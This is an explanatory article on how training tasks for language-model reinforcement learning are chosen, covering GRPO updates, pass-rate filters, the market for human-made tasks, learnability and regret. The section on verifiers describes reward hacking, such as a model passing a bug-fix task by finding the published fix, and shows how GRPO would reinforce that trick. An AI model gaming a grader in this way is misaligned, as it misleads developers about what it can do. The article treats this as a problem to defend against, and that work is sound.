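# Automated choice of training tasks in language-model self-improvement

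## How a training prompt changes a language model

In automated choice of training tasks, an algorithm or the language model itself selects the problems the model is trained on. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how probable each next token is. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict a very large body of existing text. They then adjust the weights by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training software changes the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the industry for the research group Epoch AI, trace the current wave of this training to OpenAI's model o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding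 problems with checkable answers. Laboratories have since extended it to spreadsheets, simulated websites and other office work.

People usually choose the problems a language model trains on, because training needs problems whose answers can be scored reliably, but researchers have begun to let software make some or all of these choices. It is still unsettled whether this lets a model improve on more kinds of task or only improve faster on the same ones. Much of the dispute is about how training on a single problem changes the model's weights.

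### One puzzle, eight attempts

In a Countdown puzzle, the solver might have to make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, using each number exactly once and only the four basic operations. One solution is 3 × 5 + 7 + 2. Countdown is a common test bed for training methods, partly because, as *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) points out, success depends more on problem-solving than on mathematical knowledge.

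The prompt is the text that gives the model the puzzle, and it usually contains more than the puzzle. The Countdown prompt in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) also has instructions to think in at most ten sentences and to write the final equation between two markers, so that software can find it.

Checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts 1,152 paths to search with four starting numbers, whereas a few lines of code can evaluate a proposed expression, confirm that each number appears once and compare the result with 24. This program is called the verifier. For other problems, the verifier may be a proof checker, an answer key or a second model acting as judge. A task consists of a prompt, a means of scoring the answer, and any software that the model acts in. Barber and Denain,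 however, count only the prompt and the grader as the task, and call the surrounding software, such as a code repository or a working copy of a website, the environment. Countdown needs no such software.

The model attempts the puzzle eight times. Each complete attempt is a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model samples each token at random from the probabilities its weights assign. Suppose two rollouts end in 3 × 5 + 7 + 2 and one in 7 × 3 + 5 − 2. Another ends in (5 + 7) × 2, which equals 24 but leaves out the 3. The remaining four end in near misses such as 2 × 7 + 5 + 3, which is 22. The verifier gives the first three rollouts a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. The share that succeeds is the pass rate, p, which here is 3/8, or 0.375. This is only a rough estimate for this puzzle and this model at this moment, because another eight rollouts might well produce two successes,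 or five.

The next step is the update, and the method that most of the work on task choice assumes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each rollout against the others on the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

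score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In the example the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48. Each correct rollout therefore scores (1 − 0.375) / 0.48, or about +1.29, and each wrong one (0 − 0.375) / 0.48, or about −0.77. The training software then adjusts the weights so that the tokens in rollouts with positive scores become more probable in their context and the tokens in rollouts with negative scores less probable. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how good a rollout is, whereas GRPO compares each rollout with the others.

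Every token in a rollout receives the same score, so if a successful attempt began with a pointless detour, the detour is reinforced as much as the step that solved the puzzle. Separating useful habits from accidental ones takes many prompts. GRPO also limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. One Countdown puzzle therefore changes the weights very little, and training requires many updates. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

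A model trained to make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 will probably never see that puzzle again, so the gain must come from habits that carry over to other puzzles. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* describes one such habit changing in Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model trained on Countdown. The model at first commented on its results (8 × 35 is 280, which is too high) and later tried one combination after another without comment. Llama-3.2-3B, a model of the same size, changed very differently under the same training. What a model learns from a prompt depends on what it already tends to do when given that prompt.

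### When all eight attempts get the same mark

Suppose instead that all eight rollouts succeed. Every reward is 1 and the group average is 1, so each reward minus the average is 0. If all eight fail, every reward is 0 and the average is 0, so the difference is again 0. (The standard deviation is also 0 in both cases, so implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.) Every score is therefore 0, no token becomes more or less probable, and the computation used for the eight rollouts produces no change in the weights, because GRPO relies on differences in reward between attempts.

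A question often contributes nothing to training because every rollout fails. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and counted how many rollouts each question needed before the first correct one. More than 28% of the questions needed at least eight. The model first solved another question, a school word problem about sit-ups, on its tenth attempt, so that question would contribute to training with twelve rollouts but not with eight. The researchers propose dividing the rollouts unevenly, for instance four to an easier question and twelve to that one, so that more questions produce a mixture of successes and failures.

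The rule has an exception when the verifier gives partial credit. In the Countdown experiments of *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026), a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0. Eight wrong attempts can then still change the weights if some are in the right format and others are not, but the model can learn only the format from them.

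Eight failures also do not show whether a puzzle is impossible or just beyond the model's present ability. Nobody can make 24 from four 1s, for example, and a model that tries gets the same eight zero rewards as it would on a solvable puzzle that is too hard for it.

A pool is a fixed collection of tasks gathered before training starts. As the model improves, more of these tasks approach eight successes out of eight and stop changing the model, while the hardest may stay at zero throughout. Which tasks the model sees, and when, therefore determines how much of the computation changes the model. A curriculum is a rule for choosing the tasks and their order. The simplest kind goes through the pool in random order. A curriculum is automated if an algorithm applies it to the model's current results.

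### Who decides what

Researchers describe many of these systems as self-improvement loops. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process that runs without continuing human annotation and in which each round builds on the results of the one before. A system may still use outside parts such as verifiers. Nearly any automated reinforcement learning meets this definition, so it helps to ask what each system passes from one round to the next and what people fixed before the loop started. There are five main arrangements.

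In the simplest training loop, people choose a fixed pool of questions. DeepSeek's reasoning pool held 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-competition questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The model learns from its own attempts, which is why DeepSeek speaks of self-evolution, but its results on one question don't affect which question comes next. People also decided which kinds of questions to include. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, for example, because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

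An algorithm can also choose the training questions from a pool that people made. In *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025), the model tries several times as many candidate questions as the next update needs, usually with eight attempts at each, and then trains on the questions where its success was most mixed. Given 20,000 Countdown puzzles, such an algorithm would favour those like the example above, with three successes in eight, and skip those the model always solves. The model's results therefore determine what it practises on next. People still supply each question and its answer, and the algorithm cannot choose a question outside the pool.

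Some tasks come from a procedural generator, a program that turns a few settings into unlimited problems of one kind. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) have an algorithm adjust these settings for Countdown and other puzzles. For Countdown, the settings are how many numbers the player gets, the range they come from, the range of the target and the permitted operations. One combination might give four numbers between 1 and 10 with targets from 20 to 100, and another six numbers between 1 and 100 with targets from 100 to 1,000. As the model's results change, the algorithm moves towards settings that produce puzzles the model solves some of the time. Unlike a fixed pool, the generator never runs out of problems. But people wrote the generator and its list of settings, and the algorithm cannot make a Countdown generator produce any other kind of puzzle.

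The model can also write the tasks itself, while something outside the model scores the attempts. It then plays two roles, a proposer that writes a task and a solver that attempts it. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes a precursor in robotics, in which one trained agent set goals for another and earned a reward when the other failed. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it, and Python runs the program to find the true output. The solver may then have to predict that output from the program and the input, and Python checks the prediction. Because the program has already run, the task certainly has an answer, whereas a Countdown puzzle written by a proposer could have no solution, as the four 1s show.

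Zhao and colleagues use a method related to GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average over all tasks of the same type and role, so eight failed attempts at one task can still change the weights, making those attempts less likely. They discourage hopeless and trivial tasks through the proposer's reward, which is zero for any task that the solver always or never solves.

In *Absolute Zero*, the training loop produces the tasks as well as the attempts, and earlier tasks serve as examples for writing new ones. The title refers to the absence of collected training questions, but people still made many of the decisions. Zhao and colleagues chose three forms of task (predict an output, find an input that gives a stated output, write a program that fits some examples) and wrote the model's instructions for proposing tasks, along with the formula for rewarding it as a proposer. They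 banned potentially harmful software packages and rejected any program that gave different outputs on two runs. They also started the loop with one program that simply returns its input, though they note that the model could have begun without it. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, people supply the topic, such as arithmetic.

Finally, the model can write both the task and its check. In *R-Zero*, one copy of the model, the Challenger, writes problems, and another, the Solver, attempts each one several times. The most common answer among those attempts is treated as correct. Suppose the true answer to a word problem is 10, and of eight attempts, three arrive at 10 and five at 12. The vote makes 12 the "correct" answer, so the update strengthens the five wrong attempts. An outside checker would have led the update to strengthen the three right ones instead. The method relies on wrong answers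 being scattered, as they often are, so that a true answer with only three votes may still win.

Voting doesn't help when a task has no single right answer, as with an essay or a piece of advice. For these tasks, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a third model, a judge, alongside the proposer and the solver. The judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. For instance, the solver's answer ranks above the proposer's because training rewards only the solver for answering well. This is a reasonable human assumption, but it may not hold for every pair. The judge starts as an existing reward model, which other researchers had already trained to score answers. People also wrote the penalty that keeps the proposer from repeatedly submitting the same task.

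## Why people usually choose the prompts

An algorithm can pick training tasks and a model can write them, yet the companies with the largest training budgets mostly pay people to do both. Barber and Denain asked 18 people, at AI laboratories and at the firms that supply them, what makes a good task. Their answers, together with what the suppliers have published, make a case for using people that rests on four premises. A reward is useful only if the verifier is sound. A task has to be hard for the model but not impossible. The tasks together should resemble the work people want done. And because computing is expensive, training on a poor task wastes far more money than the task cost to make.

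### The market for tasks

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 startups that build reinforcement learning (RL) tasks and the software around them. Almost all are small, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. Some pay overseas developers to copy a site such as DoorDash, so that a model can practise ordering food without placing real orders. A copy costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Older companies that used to sell hand-labelled data, such as Mercor and Surge, now sell tasks as well. They mainly offer access to doctors, lawyers and finance professionals who can write a problem, a reference answer and the marking criteria. Laboratories also employ their own task writers, partly to keep their training priorities secret and partly to avoid the suppliers' margins.

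According to Barber and Denain, a single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, though very complicated software tasks occasionally reach $20,000. Exclusive use of the material costs four or five times as much as shared use. A close copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. That is still much less than the cost of computing, which for OpenAI's research and development should come to about $19 billion in 2026.

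### A verifier that the model can't fool

The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model that has to repair a bug in an old version of a program might search for the published fix, or read later versions of the code if they are still in the working copy.

GRPO makes this worse when the task is hard. Suppose seven of eight rollouts attempt the task legitimately and fail, and the eighth passes by a trick. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the trick scores +2.65 and each failure scores −0.38. The trick's score is twice that of each correct attempt in the Countdown example, where three of the eight succeeded. The update reinforces only the trick, exactly as it would a real solution.

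A verifier can also be too strict. Mechanize, a company that sells software-engineering tasks to AI laboratories, gives two examples in a description of the job for prospective engineers. In one, the grader checked for a particular parameter name that the model had no way of knowing. In the other, the prompt told the model to push its work to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the repository and pushed to the main branch there. It scored zero because the grader checked only the original.

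An engineer at Mechanize spends roughly a week on each task, and most of the effort goes into the grader. Programmed tests are reliable, but the prompt must spell out every detail they check. A language model grading against a list of criteria is more flexible, but it may give the same work different grades. Engineers combine the two and then revise the result many times.

This produces few tasks. If each of Mechanize's 35 or so staff finished one a week, the company would make about 1,750 a year. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. At one task per person a week, Mechanize would need about 14 years to make that many. Hiring more people doesn't easily fix this. Barber and Denain's interviewees could find experts but struggled to manage them and check their work, and one researcher wondered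 how to be sure that contractors weren't getting a language model to write the tasks.

Automated pipelines produce many tasks by reusing work that people have already done. Kourabi and Patel give the example of SWE-rebench, which starts from about 450,000 code changes on GitHub. It keeps those with tests and a decent description of the problem, and uses a language model to work out how to install each program. It then runs the tests and keeps a change only if at least one test fails on the old code and every failing test passes once the original programmer's fix is applied. This leaves 21,336 tasks.

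This check, called fail-to-pass validation, catches broken tests but not weak ones. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) used a language model to judge coding tasks that had already passed it. The judge rejected 30% because their tests could reward a wrong fix, and it found another 17.6% too restrictive. SWE-rebench was one of the three collections judged, and at least 3,532 of its tasks failed. Programmers wrote SWE-rebench's tests, but they wrote them to check one particular fix, and a model in training will find other code that passes them. Human-written tests are therefore not always sound, and it seems to matter more that a person or a model checks each task for ways to cheat.

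Software now does much of the inspecting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing tasks whose answer a model could guess from the prompt alone, and tasks that passed when nothing in the environment had changed. A judge then read the prompts, the marking criteria and some sample attempts, and flagged contradictory requests and graders that tested for things nobody had asked for. *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026) describes inspection that continues during training, in which Microsoft uses each graded run to improve the simulated environment, its tasks and its verifiers as well as the model. Microsoft simulates websites because the live web doesn't reset between attempts, slows down automated visitors, and has no record of the right outcome, so a second model would have to judge success from a screenshot.

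### Hard, but not hopeless

A model learns nothing from a task if all eight of its attempts earn the same reward, so buyers want tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One supplier distrusted tasks with a 0% pass rate because they might be impossible, unless a second person had solved them without seeing the answer. A laboratory might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Buyers like a mix of tasks, with some at 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, because the model becomes able to solve the ones at 0% as it improves.

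A low pass rate is hard to detect in a small sample. A task that the model solves 2% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts and a 73% chance in 64. People who screen with 16 rollouts will therefore discard most of the tasks at the bottom of the range the interviewees wanted.

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI to repair real bugs from GitHub projects. The model earned a reward of 1 if its fix passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, they screened the problems with 16 tries each and selected 1,200 that the model had solved at least once. Every 100 training steps, they added 500 problems chosen at random from those the current model had failed in all 16 tries.

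The first rule is easy to defend because it frees computing for problems that can change the model. The second is odder, because the model made only ten attempts at each problem during training, and a problem with a true pass rate of 2% produces a success in ten attempts less than a fifth of the time. Many of the 500 added problems probably contributed nothing at first. Elsewhere, the paper describes the rule differently. The researchers wait until the success rate on the current set passes a threshold, then bring back problems that began with a success rate of zero but have since improved. That version would avoid much of the waste.

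It isn't clear how much the schedule helped. The finished model fixed 60.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, when it could choose among 40 of its own candidate fixes using 40 tests it had also written. But Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning ablation tested a different technique, replaying recent successful attempts. The schedule is a simple automated curriculum, in that the model's current results determine which problems qualify. People chose the numbers, though, and the schedule would have added the 500 new problems at the set time however well the model was doing.

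Other hand-set rules disagree with this one and with each other. In *Vela* (2026), the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answers each task four times, and the task is kept if the average score is between 0.2 and 0.8. After this filter and a check on the quality of the worked solutions, about 75,000 of 100,000 tasks remained. *rl environments are worthless*, by the supplier Chakra, says laboratories expect a "pass@5" below 30%. If pass@5 has its usual meaning, the chance of at least one success in five attempts, the model solves such a task less than 7% of the time. With simple right-or-wrong scoring, Vela's filter would discard about three-quarters or more of the tasks that Chakra calls suitable. The thresholds differ partly because Vela's developers were collecting worked solutions to train on, while Chakra has reinforcement learning in mind. Nobody seems to have derived either threshold.

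Any pool that people choose in this way also becomes too easy as the model improves, at a rate that the people writing replacements don't control. New recruits at Mechanize usually underestimate current models, and the company advises taking the first idea and making it ten times harder. It expects tasks to become complex enough to need teams of engineers. A supplier then has to put more work into each task just to keep up with the models. This is the strongest practical reason to let an algorithm adjust difficulty, because software can remeasure a pass rate every hour.

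### Work that somebody wants done

One supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and demand has been growing for office tasks such as filing an expense report, building a summary table in a spreadsheet, or updating customer records. The supplier said that knowledge of the field matters more for these tasks than skill in machine learning. Software companies are natural partners too, since a company like Salesforce knows the quirks of its own product better than anyone.

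Laboratories pay for new kinds of training task to widen a model's abilities, which is weak evidence that a model improves mainly on the kinds of work it practises. If practice on puzzles also made models good at expense reports, laboratories would have little reason to pay $300,000 for a copy of Slack. But they could be wrong about how well skills transfer between tasks, or they could be paying to reach the same abilities sooner.

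The tasks people choose don't perfectly match useful work either. One supplier said laboratories look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable, which leaves out a lot of valuable work. A laboratory researcher complained that many of the copied websites are too buggy to be useful. Even in coding, many different fixes pass the same tests, whether or not they are well designed.

Training tasks can resemble real work without anyone writing them. Every GitHub bug in SWE-rebench is a problem that a programmer had. A company such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from its users' records. In these cases people supply the work without choosing the prompts.

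A deeper objection is that a system may learn little from tasks written by people less capable than it is. A grader checks only what its author thought to include, so a model may get no credit for an answer better than the author imagined. This hardly matters for problems such as Countdown, where any correct answer is easy to check, but it matters more for large design problems, where the author has to anticipate what good work looks like.

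But Mechanize's examples of useful failures suggest that the objection has limits. In one, the model settled an ambiguity itself when it should have asked the people affected. In another, it ignored the conventions of the existing code. Both failures are judged by what particular people want from the work, and those people remain the authority on that however capable the model becomes. Human-written tasks probably become outdated fastest where there is a correct answer that software can check, and such tasks are also the easiest to generate automatically.

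### What a poor task costs

The last premise has an arithmetic version. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, published in August of that year, estimated the computing that a laboratory would soon spend on each task. They took 500,000 tokens for one rollout, at $15 per million tokens, with 64 rollouts per task:

500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task per training run

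Laboratories reuse tasks, so the essay assumes that each is used five times, which brings the computing cost per task to $2,400. It compares spending only $100 on such a task to fitting cheap tyres to a Ferrari. It therefore predicted that within about a year laboratories would prefer quality to quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models. It also expected them to move away from procedurally generated tasks and from tasks that large numbers of low-paid contractors produce.

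The three men ran Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks, and the essay ends with a job advertisement, so its inputs are worth checking. All of them are open to argument. The $15 was the public price of output from xAI's model Grok 4. That is what a laboratory gives up by training if it could have sold the computing to customers at that price. Erdil and colleagues forecast the 500,000 tokens by multiplying the typical rollout length at the time, about 100,000, by the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI had observed. With 100,000 tokens, the cost over five uses is $480, close to the $500 they gave as the sensible minimum price at the time. The essay attributes the 64 rollouts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported 16 per question for R1-Zero, which would cut the lifetime cost from $2,400 to $600.

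Other estimates vary even more. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated that the computing for a hard software task costs roughly $10 to $1,000. One reader replied that this was ten or a hundred times too low, since the task might need closer to 10,000 rollouts.

Whether cheap or expensive tasks are the better buy depends on how much a laboratory spends on computing for each one. As an invented example, suppose that half of all $100 tasks are faulty but only a tenth of $2,000 tasks are. If computing costs $2,400 per task, the total cost per sound task is $5,000 for the $100 tasks and about $4,900 for the $2,000 tasks. If computing costs $600 per task, the totals are $1,400 and about $2,900.

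Both calculations assume that the laboratory discovers a fault only after paying for all the training. If it first runs eight rollouts on each cheap task, at $7.50 each, and discards the faulty half, a sound cheap task costs about $2,700 in total, even at the higher computing price. So the argument depends less on the $2,400 than on whether faults are cheap to find. A few rollouts will show that a task is trivial or too hard for the model, but not that the model is passing it by cheating. Careful human work on the grader is most valuable for catching that fault, because training on such a task teaches the model to cheat as well as wasting computing.

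### How the prediction fared

The one-year period in Mechanize's prediction ended in August 2026. Around the start of 2026, the interviewees put the price of most tasks at $200 to $2,000, so only the top of that range reaches the predicted few thousand dollars.

Investors and laboratories kept paying for the people who make tasks. In July, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported one supplier buying another, and *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported a large investment in a third. In August, Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026), which describes the grading as Mechanize's actual product. By September, Besiroglu and reportedly more than ten Mechanize engineers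 had joined Google DeepMind, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. Google evidently valued the skill of making good tasks. But hiring people with that skill is different from paying thousands of dollars for each task, and it would also make sense for a laboratory that planned to automate the work.

The prediction that developers would also move away from cheap tasks looks wrong wherever they have published their methods. Alibaba's SWE-Universe (2026) contains almost a million coding environments with their verifiers, according to the Centre for Software Excellence's *MindForge*. *Arctic-SWE* started from validated tasks in large existing collections and released 7,500, and *Vela* started from 100,000 candidates. In both projects, the developers responded to the warning about quality by producing or gathering tasks in bulk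 and using software to remove the bad ones, without paying thousands of dollars a task.

However, published methods may not be typical. The biggest buyers of human-made tasks are the American laboratories, and most of that market is not public. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel thought that laboratories still concentrated on human-made data, though they also expected them to be mining GitHub automatically. Mechanize also combines human and AI work. Its engineers already write little code themselves and spend most of their time directing coding agents. The company uses AI for parts of task creation and is trying to automate some quality checks because human reviewers don't have enough time.

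## What makes a prompt informative

The pass-rate limits that task buyers apply come mostly from experience, but researchers also have some theory about which prompts are worth training on. The theory depends on the difference between difficult and informative prompts. A prompt is difficult if the model's pass rate on it is low, and informative if one update on it can improve the model a lot. Prompts with a pass rate of 0 are the most difficult, but they are completely uninformative under GRPO. A prompt that the model solves half the time is only moderately difficult but may be very informative.

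### The argument for middling pass rates

Foster and colleagues' LILO method trains on the questions with the most mixed results, and they give a mathematical reason for this choice. They rate each question by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the model's pass rate. This is the variance of the model's success on the question. It is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.16 at 0.2, 0.0475 at 0.05, and 0 if the model always succeeds or always fails.

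Take one question, and let J be the model's expected reward on it. If answers are simply right or wrong, J is the pass rate. The gradient of J is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the rate at which J rises as that weight increases. If the training software moves the weights a small distance along the gradient, with step size β, then

improvement in J ≈ β × (length of gradient)²

The length counts twice because a longer gradient moves the weights further and also means that J rises more for each unit they move.

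The gradient is an average over rollouts. Each rollout contributes a push, the change in the weights that would make that rollout more probable, multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Pushes in different directions partly cancel, so the squared length of the average is at most the average of the squared lengths. If the size of a rollout's push has nothing to do with the size of its advantage, that average splits into two factors:

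(length of gradient)² ≤ (average squared push) × (average squared advantage)

The advantage is 1 − p for a success, which has probability p, and −p for a failure, which has probability 1 − p. Its average square is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). So one small step can improve the model on this question by at most some factor times p(1 − p), the question's learnability.

The argument assumes that the step is small and that pushes and advantages are uncorrelated, both token by token and over whole rollouts. It also assumes that the average squared push is about the same for every question, since larger pushes on hard questions could otherwise make up for their low learnability. Foster and colleagues checked this on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and found correlations between −0.02 and −0.05. These are tiny, although the paper's table marks them as statistically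 significant while its caption says they are not.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem only puts a ceiling on how much a question can teach in one step. A question with low learnability can't teach much, but one with high learnability might not either. The paper's conclusion that prioritising learnability maximises expected improvement goes further than the theorem supports. J also covers only the question the model is training on, so the theorem doesn't show whether the model gets better at anything else.

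Foster and colleagues also compared learnability with the squared length of the gradient. For PPO, the older method with a second model, the correlation was 0.71 on MATH and 0.38 on GSM8K. For a method that only subtracts the average reward, it was 0.43 and 0.15. Learnability therefore predicts the size of the step, but for the latter method it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation even on MATH.

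### What GRPO's division changes

GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which is about √(p(1 − p)), so the average squared advantage becomes p(1 − p) / p(1 − p), or 1, at every pass rate between 0 and 1. Foster and colleagues note that this removes learnability from their ceiling, and that several attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero worked much better without the division. But in their own measurements on MATH, learnability still correlated with the squared gradient, at 0.38 with the division compared with 0.42 without it.

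An identity proved by Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, accounts for this. For a group of n rollouts with k successes, the GRPO update is exactly

s × (average push of the correct rollouts − average push of the incorrect ones), where s = √(k(n − k)) / n

Here s is the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. The upper bound counts each rollout's contribution separately, but in the actual update, whatever the correct and incorrect rollouts have in common cancels out. Without the division, the multiplier would be s² instead of s, so dividing weakens the preference for evenly split groups but does not remove it.

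Faro and colleagues remove the preference by dividing by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the rewards from their mean. The multiplier is then one half for every mixed group. By comparison, with no division, a group with one success in eight has a multiplier 44% as large as that of an evenly split group, and with GRPO's division it is 66% as large. Faro and colleagues chose their rule so that tasks the model has only just begun to solve would not be at a disadvantage.

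A larger multiplier isn't always better. Bay and Yearick describe s as the size of the update, but that is true only if the difference between the two averages has the same length in every group. When a group has only one success, the "average" correct push comes from that one rollout, so any detour or trick in it also gets full weight.

The division also changes the training objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that plain reinforcement learning raises the average pass rate, while GRPO comes close to raising the average of arcsin √p. On that scale, raising a prompt's pass rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to rare successes even before any prompts are selected.

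Even the rule that eight failures provide no training signal depends on the training method. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every wrong answer a fixed penalty instead of comparing answers with the group average. Training on a group of failures then makes those answers less likely, and the paper proves that on average this raises the chance of at least one success in a group of the same size. The effect is proportional to how fast the pass rate changes with the model's weights, so it is still zero for an impossible puzzle, such as making 24 from four 1s.

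### The chance of a mixed group

Under standard GRPO, a prompt has to produce at least one success and one failure before it can teach anything. If the n rollouts are independent, they all succeed with probability pⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of a mixed group = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight rollouts, the chance that a group is mixed, meaning it has at least one pass and one failure, is 0.99 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.83 at 0.2 and 0.34 at 0.05. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this chance to define medium difficulty, requiring at least 80% of groups to be mixed. Pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8 meet this requirement. At 0.1 or 0.9, only 57% of groups of eight would be mixed.

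Much ordinary training falls outside that range. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform.

The chance of a mixed group also depends on the number of rollouts. Tasks with a 2% pass rate, which some buyers accept, usually give a mixed group with 64 rollouts, but only 15% of the time with eight. Bay and Yearick calculate how many rollouts a prompt needs to give, on average, 95% of the signal from a very large group. A prompt with a 50% pass rate needs 11, and one with a 5% pass rate needs 69. Whether a prompt is informative therefore depends on the model, the training rule and the number of rollouts.

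### Learning progress and regret

Learnability and the mixed-group formula both predict whether a model could learn from a prompt. A more direct approach is to train the model on the prompt and measure how much it improves. This improvement is called learning progress.

The idea is older than language models. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a curious machine when its predictions improve. A machine rewarded for surprise would instead keep watching random static for ever, because it can never learn to predict it. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tried a similar idea in developmental robotics, which models robot learning on infant learning. Their robot dog divided its possible activities into regions and favoured those where its prediction errors were falling fastest. It moved from simple activities to harder ones without a programmed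 schedule.

The approach later spread to unsupervised environment design, in which a program generates the environments that an agent trains in. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) trains a teacher that sets the features of simulated mazes and walking courses. The student trains in each new environment and then retakes the same tests. The teacher's reward is the sum of the changes in the student's scores, minus a penalty if the gains are uneven, because a large gain on some tests can hide losses on others.

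Measuring learning progress takes a lot of compute. Each piece of feedback for Li and colleagues' teacher requires a full round of student training, so they use a second model to generate additional training histories. Suppose practice raises a language model's pass rate on a prompt from 0.20 to 0.25. With eight rollouts before and eight after, the measured change has a typical error of about 0.21, four times the real improvement. Cutting the error to half the size of the improvement would take more than 500 rollouts both before and after. Estimating a prompt's value from rollouts the model has already made takes far less compute, even if it is less accurate.

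One such measure is regret, the gap between the best result thought attainable on a task and the model's current result. Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced it to environment design in 2020 with a method called PAIRED, in which one program builds environments and two agents attempt them. The builder's reward is the amount by which one agent outscores the other. It gets no reward for an impossible environment, because both agents fail, or for one that both find easy. The builder does best with environments that one agent can solve and the other has not mastered.

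Faro and colleagues have only one model, so they use its best rollout in place of the stronger agent. If at least one rollout succeeds, the attainable result is 1 and regret is 1 − p, where p is the pass rate. If none succeeds, the attainable result and the regret are both 0. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues use the same score, which they call a learnability reward, to train the model that writes tasks. This score favours tasks that the model solves rarely but at least once, whereas p(1 − p) favours tasks that it solves about half the time.

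### Why the targets differ

A task solved once in eight attempts gets a score of 7/8 under this rule, while one solved four times gets 1/2. The score therefore rises as tasks get harder, until the model fails every time and the score drops to 0. A task with a true pass rate of p solves at least one of its n rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so its average score is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p

This is highest at a pass rate of about 0.26 with eight rollouts and 0.17 with sixteen.

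| True pass rate | Learnability, p(1 − p) | Chance that 8 rollouts are mixed | Average regret, 8 rollouts | Average regret, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

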